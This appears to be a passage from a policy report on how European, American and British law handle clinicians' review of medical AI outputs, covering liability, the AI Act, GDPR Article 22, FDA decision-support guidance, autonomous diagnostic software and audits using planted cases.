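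Vendors can improve the software, but they can also change the threshold at which it flags a scan. A company that pays for every missed cancer and nothing for false alarms will lower the threshold until the software flags almost anything. Radiologists would then have to reject far more flags, and each rejection could be cited in a later lawsuit. A vendor's liability should therefore depend on whether the software performed as well as the company claimed on both missed cancers and false alarms.

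Dividing liability by control seems the most sensible of these arrangements. The doctor would answer for failing to examine a case when she had the time and information, the hospital for the working conditions and the choice of tool, and the vendor for performance worse than it had disclosed. But it is hard to prove who could have done what, and much of the evidence is in logs that belong to the hospital or the vendor. Berz argues that courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. A hospital that had deleted its reading times, or a vendor that refused to reveal its error rates, could then lose a case it might have won by producing those records.

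## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Malpractice law deals with harm that has already happened, but regulators can set conditions before anyone uses a tool. Much of the regulation of medical AI relies on a clinician to review the output. A rule can require that a person be present, or that this person be able to overrule the tool. The second requirement is much harder to enforce, because a signature doesn't show whether the reviewer could have disagreed.

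### The AI Act and automation bias

The European Union's AI Act goes further than most laws towards requiring real human control. Article 14, reproduced as amended in July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Makers must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying" on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

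Awareness is a weak safeguard, though. The physicians in the ChatGPT trials had hours of AI training, and flawed recommendations still misled them. A company might try to satisfy this part of Article 14 with a warning in the manual. The article does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, although a regulator could argue that unmeasured oversight is not known to be effective.

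The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. This resembles double reading in breast screening, but Article 14 does not require two people to check a scan that software labels normal.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital that uses a high-risk system has its own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers several of the conditions for a real decision, but it doesn't mention time. "Support" could reasonably include time, and a radiologist with 15 seconds per scan would have a good argument that she lacks it. But the article also leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources, so a hospital could argue that the time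 per scan is its decision.

Hospitals must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is far too short for screening, because missed cancers can take years to appear. By then, a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted most of the evidence of what its readers had seen.

### Which date applies to medical devices

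Hospitals do not have to comply with these two articles yet, because the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

Most medical AI falls under the later date. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which is true of the vast majority of diagnostic AI. Manufacturers had lobbied to be allowed to meet the AI requirements through the existing device rules alone. Their trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), complained that industrial AI got an exemption but medical devices did not.

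Software that triages emergency patients is on the Annex III list. It can also be a medical device, according to the draft guidelines described in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A tool in both categories would presumably have to meet the Annex III duties from December 2027 rather than from the later date.

Which list a system is on also affects what patients are told. Article 26 requires hospitals to tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them, but this duty does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A hospital would have to tell a patient whom software has triaged in an emergency department, but this article would not require it to tell a woman that software had tagged her mammogram as normal.

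Some upstream software may fall outside both lists. In its examples, the European Commission treats a system that evaluates who is eligible for a screening invitation as high-risk. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care is not high-risk, as long as nobody uses its output to set priorities. Yet a person missed by such a system may never see a clinician who could correct the mistake.

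Even the 2028 date is uncertain. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. Depending on the final text, Article 14 might never fully apply to the products discussed here.

### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law already in force, may go further. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The obvious way around this rule is to have a person sign the decision.

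The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which factors went into it and how much each counted. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

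The CJEU disagreed, holding that if whoever makes the later decision "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in the law. The agency would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

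Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The exceptions are narrower for health data. The patient must explicitly consent, or the processing must be necessary for a substantial public interest and have a basis in law. Both exceptions require safeguards.

The judgment was about credit, so applying it to a clinical risk score is a matter of interpretation. If the same reasoning applies, a doctor's signature would not be enough to keep a score outside Article 22. Much would depend on how judges decided whether the doctor had drawn strongly on the score.

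Agreement with the AI alone would be a poor test here too. In the German screening programme, almost 99 percent of the women the AI tagged as normal were cleared, but so was nearly the same share of low-scoring women in the control group. A court should therefore ask how often the decision would have been different without the score. A hospital could measure this by hiding the score in a random share of cases.

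A hospital could also point out that SCHUFA involved separate organisations. A hospital that runs the software on its own patients is answerable for both the score and the decision, and it can use its contract to require an explanation from the vendor, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller. The argument would be weaker if an outside company assessed the patients and sent the hospital only a score.

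| Arrangement | What happens after the software's output | Case for treating the output as a decision under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk mammogram left unread | The woman gets a normal result | Strong, because no person is involved |
| Score assigns one reader or two | A radiologist reads the images, but nobody reviews the assignment | Arguable, because the effect on each woman may be too small |
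| Software proposes a discharge | A specialist reviews it | Depends on what she can see and how often she would decide otherwise |
| Normal tag on a mammogram | Two radiologists read the images | Weak, if they would have decided the same without it |
| Sepsis alert | Staff examine the patient or dismiss the alert | Weak, if they often depart from it |

Under this interpretation, a European screening programme that wanted to leave low-risk mammograms unread by humans would need either each woman's explicit consent or a law that permits the practice. It would also need safeguards, such as a way to ask for a human reading. The Spanish researchers had good reason to call for more work on whether the practice is legal.

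The judgment could also encourage better review, because a hospital whose doctors depart from the score when they have reason to is in a safer legal position than one whose doctors always follow it. But if courts only counted overrides, a hospital could protect itself by overriding some outputs at random, which would harm patients.

### The American exemption

American law exempts some software from medical device regulation because a clinician can check it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software that meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with medical information, either about a patient or from other sources such as guidelines, and it must support or make recommendations to a health professional. It must also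 be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The exemption covers only software "intended" to let doctors independently review its recommendations. A product can qualify if it explains its inputs, methods and evidence clearly enough, even if no doctor ever reads the explanation. The FDA (Food and Drug Administration) recommends that the software flag missing data and show the doctor how the patient's details led to the recommendation.

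The first criterion excludes all the mammography, skin and X-ray software described so far. Sepsis alerts analyse records rather than images, but the FDA treats them as devices too, because an alarm about a life-threatening condition supports an urgent decision. The agency reasons that people rely more on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else. Most regulators' warnings about automation bias have no consequence, but this one means that a software maker can't use a doctor's review to avoid regulation if she is unlikely to have time to check the software.

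Software that loses the exemption becomes a medical device. It is not banned, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. It seems right to require more proof from the maker when a clinician can check less.

### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, and it issued a minor correction on 29 January. Under the old version, software generally had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may suggest a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history.

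According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has changed how it enforces the statute but not how it interprets it. The FDA also moved the restriction on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, with little practical effect. The guidance does not specify which decisions are urgent or how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

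The last omission matters when the advice is wrong, because software that confidently recommends the wrong antibiotic will also present it as the only sensible choice. But the old preference for lists was not obviously safer. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses much more often when GPT-4 gave them five possibilities than when it gave just one diagnosis.

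Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington does not see a fundamental deregulatory shift, while Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls the FDA's activity that month a significant shift. Covington's view is more accurate for the software in this report, since image analysis and urgent alerts remain regulated, but the change could be considerable for a chatbot that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's notes. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, criticise the FDA for making more than minor changes without asking for public comment, which they call unusual.

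Under the guidance, software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation is not a device if she reviews and finalises the report. If the software also analyses the image, it is a device. This protects her own examination of the scan, but she could still approve the draft without reading it, and the guidance does not require anyone to check how often that happens.

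A separate American rule, issued in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, deals with discrimination. It requires hospitals, insurers and other organisations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify "patient care decision support tools" that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. These duties have applied since May 2025.

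The discrimination rule places the duty on the organisation, which makes sense because a hospital can compare results across thousands of cases. If a tool underestimates risk in one group of patients by a few points, a doctor is unlikely to notice it from her own cases. But the rule does not require a clinician to review each output or set a standard for how well she must do it.

### Presence and control in the UK

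In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, so it focuses mainly on the product and the purpose its maker claims for it. NHS England leaves the final decision to a healthcare professional, and the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI. Doctors therefore have authority and accountability, but their employers largely determine how much control they have.

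British data protection law comes closer to requiring control. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22 and treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. If a doctor signs a batch of outputs without opening the records, it would be difficult to call her involvement meaningful. A doctor who glances at each case for a few seconds would be much harder to classify, and British courts have yet to settle what counts as meaningful involvement with clinical software.

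### Authorising software to work alone

Regulators can also approve software to act without a human reviewer. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, without a specialist checking the images first.

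*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre. Sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity 90.7 percent. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would find about 87 of them, miss 13 and refer 84 people unnecessarily.

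An eye specialist sees everyone the software refers and can correct the 84 false alarms, but nobody reviews the 13 patients it wrongly clears until their next test. The Spanish mammography trial divided cases in the same way. This division is easier to accept for diabetic eye disease because the damage usually develops slowly, the test is repeated every year, and many patients would otherwise not have had their eyes examined.

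Responsibility is also easier to assign, because no doctor is supposed to read the images and so none can be blamed for failing to check them. The company behind IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. A clinic could still be at fault if it used the software on patients outside the approved group or failed to pass on a referral.

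The law professor Nicholson Price thinks regulators should use this approach more widely. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument that current rules rely on clinicians who lack the time and expertise to evaluate software. He cites a pneumonia algorithm that worked well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A doctor reading one X-ray would have had little chance of noticing this.

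Price wants developers to test how their products perform with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to check random samples after the products reach the market. This would help even with software that clinicians will continue to supervise, because a company that has to show how its product performs alone cannot assume that a doctor will catch the mistakes. Smaller hospitals, which often lack the staff to evaluate the software themselves, would benefit most.

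His approach works best for a narrow task with a clear right answer. IDx-DR looks for one disease in one kind of image, whereas a doctor examining a breathless patient has to consider dozens of conditions and decide which tests to order. Random checks would also be slow to reveal a modest decline in performance, as in breast screening. In the meantime, Price recommends giving clinicians clear and limited roles in oversight, with training and continued monitoring. The safety-net alert is a good example, because the reader knows which region to look at and what to decide.

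### Ben Green's objection

Some critics believe that rules requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on the use of algorithms by public bodies. He found that the policies relied on people to do things that research suggests people cannot do reliably, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's output and correcting its mistakes.

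Green's more serious criticism is that these policies legitimise bad tools. An agency can answer concerns about a faulty algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. The agency then adopts software it might otherwise have rejected, and that person takes the blame when it fails. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a European policy expert quoted as Walter similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

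Parts of the medical evidence support Green, including Cigna's defence that doctors had made its bulk refusals. But he was writing about government decisions such as policing and welfare, where it can be impossible to establish the right answer, whereas in medicine a biopsy often provides one. The dermatologists who checked DERM's proposed discharges did catch errors, and it would be a mistake to remove such reviewers because reviewers elsewhere do badly.

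The best reply to Green is that a law can require proof that the review works, which is close to his own proposal. He wants agencies to justify their planned form of human oversight with evidence before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that justification for public approval.

A screening service could get the proof from planted cases. Suppose its readers review 40,000 examinations a year that the software has tagged normal, and an outside body secretly adds 200 cancers tagged the same way. If the readers catch 120, the service can be fairly confident that their true catch rate is between 53 and 67 percent. If there are 20 radiologists, each would see only ten planted cancers, which is too few to judge them individually.

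Because of the prevalence effect, readers would probably do better on this test than in routine work. One planted cancer in 200 is about 29 times the rate at which German doctors confirmed cancers among tagged examinations. But if readers missed most of the planted cancers, the service could no longer claim that its readers were protecting patients. Airports already use a similar method: software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether security staff notice them.

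Planted cases would have to be combined with an audit of sampled overrides and approvals, because a department could catch every planted cancer by recalling far too many women. Where outcomes take years to emerge, independent specialists could review the sampled cases without seeing the software's output.

Green could reply that such tests might become another formality. A hospital could warn its staff when planted cases were coming, or use one good result to defend a tool for years. The law would therefore need to set a consequence for failure. It could bar a hospital that failed from citing human review as a safeguard until the hospital had given its staff more time or changed the workflow. If that didn't help, the hospital would have to stop using the software unless it was good enough for a regulator to authorise it to work alone.

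The AI Act may leave room to judge human oversight by the errors reviewers catch, instead of by the warnings and override buttons on their screens. The Act requires oversight to be effective, and the bodies writing the technical standards and guidance could still define effectiveness this way. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because those documents were not ready.
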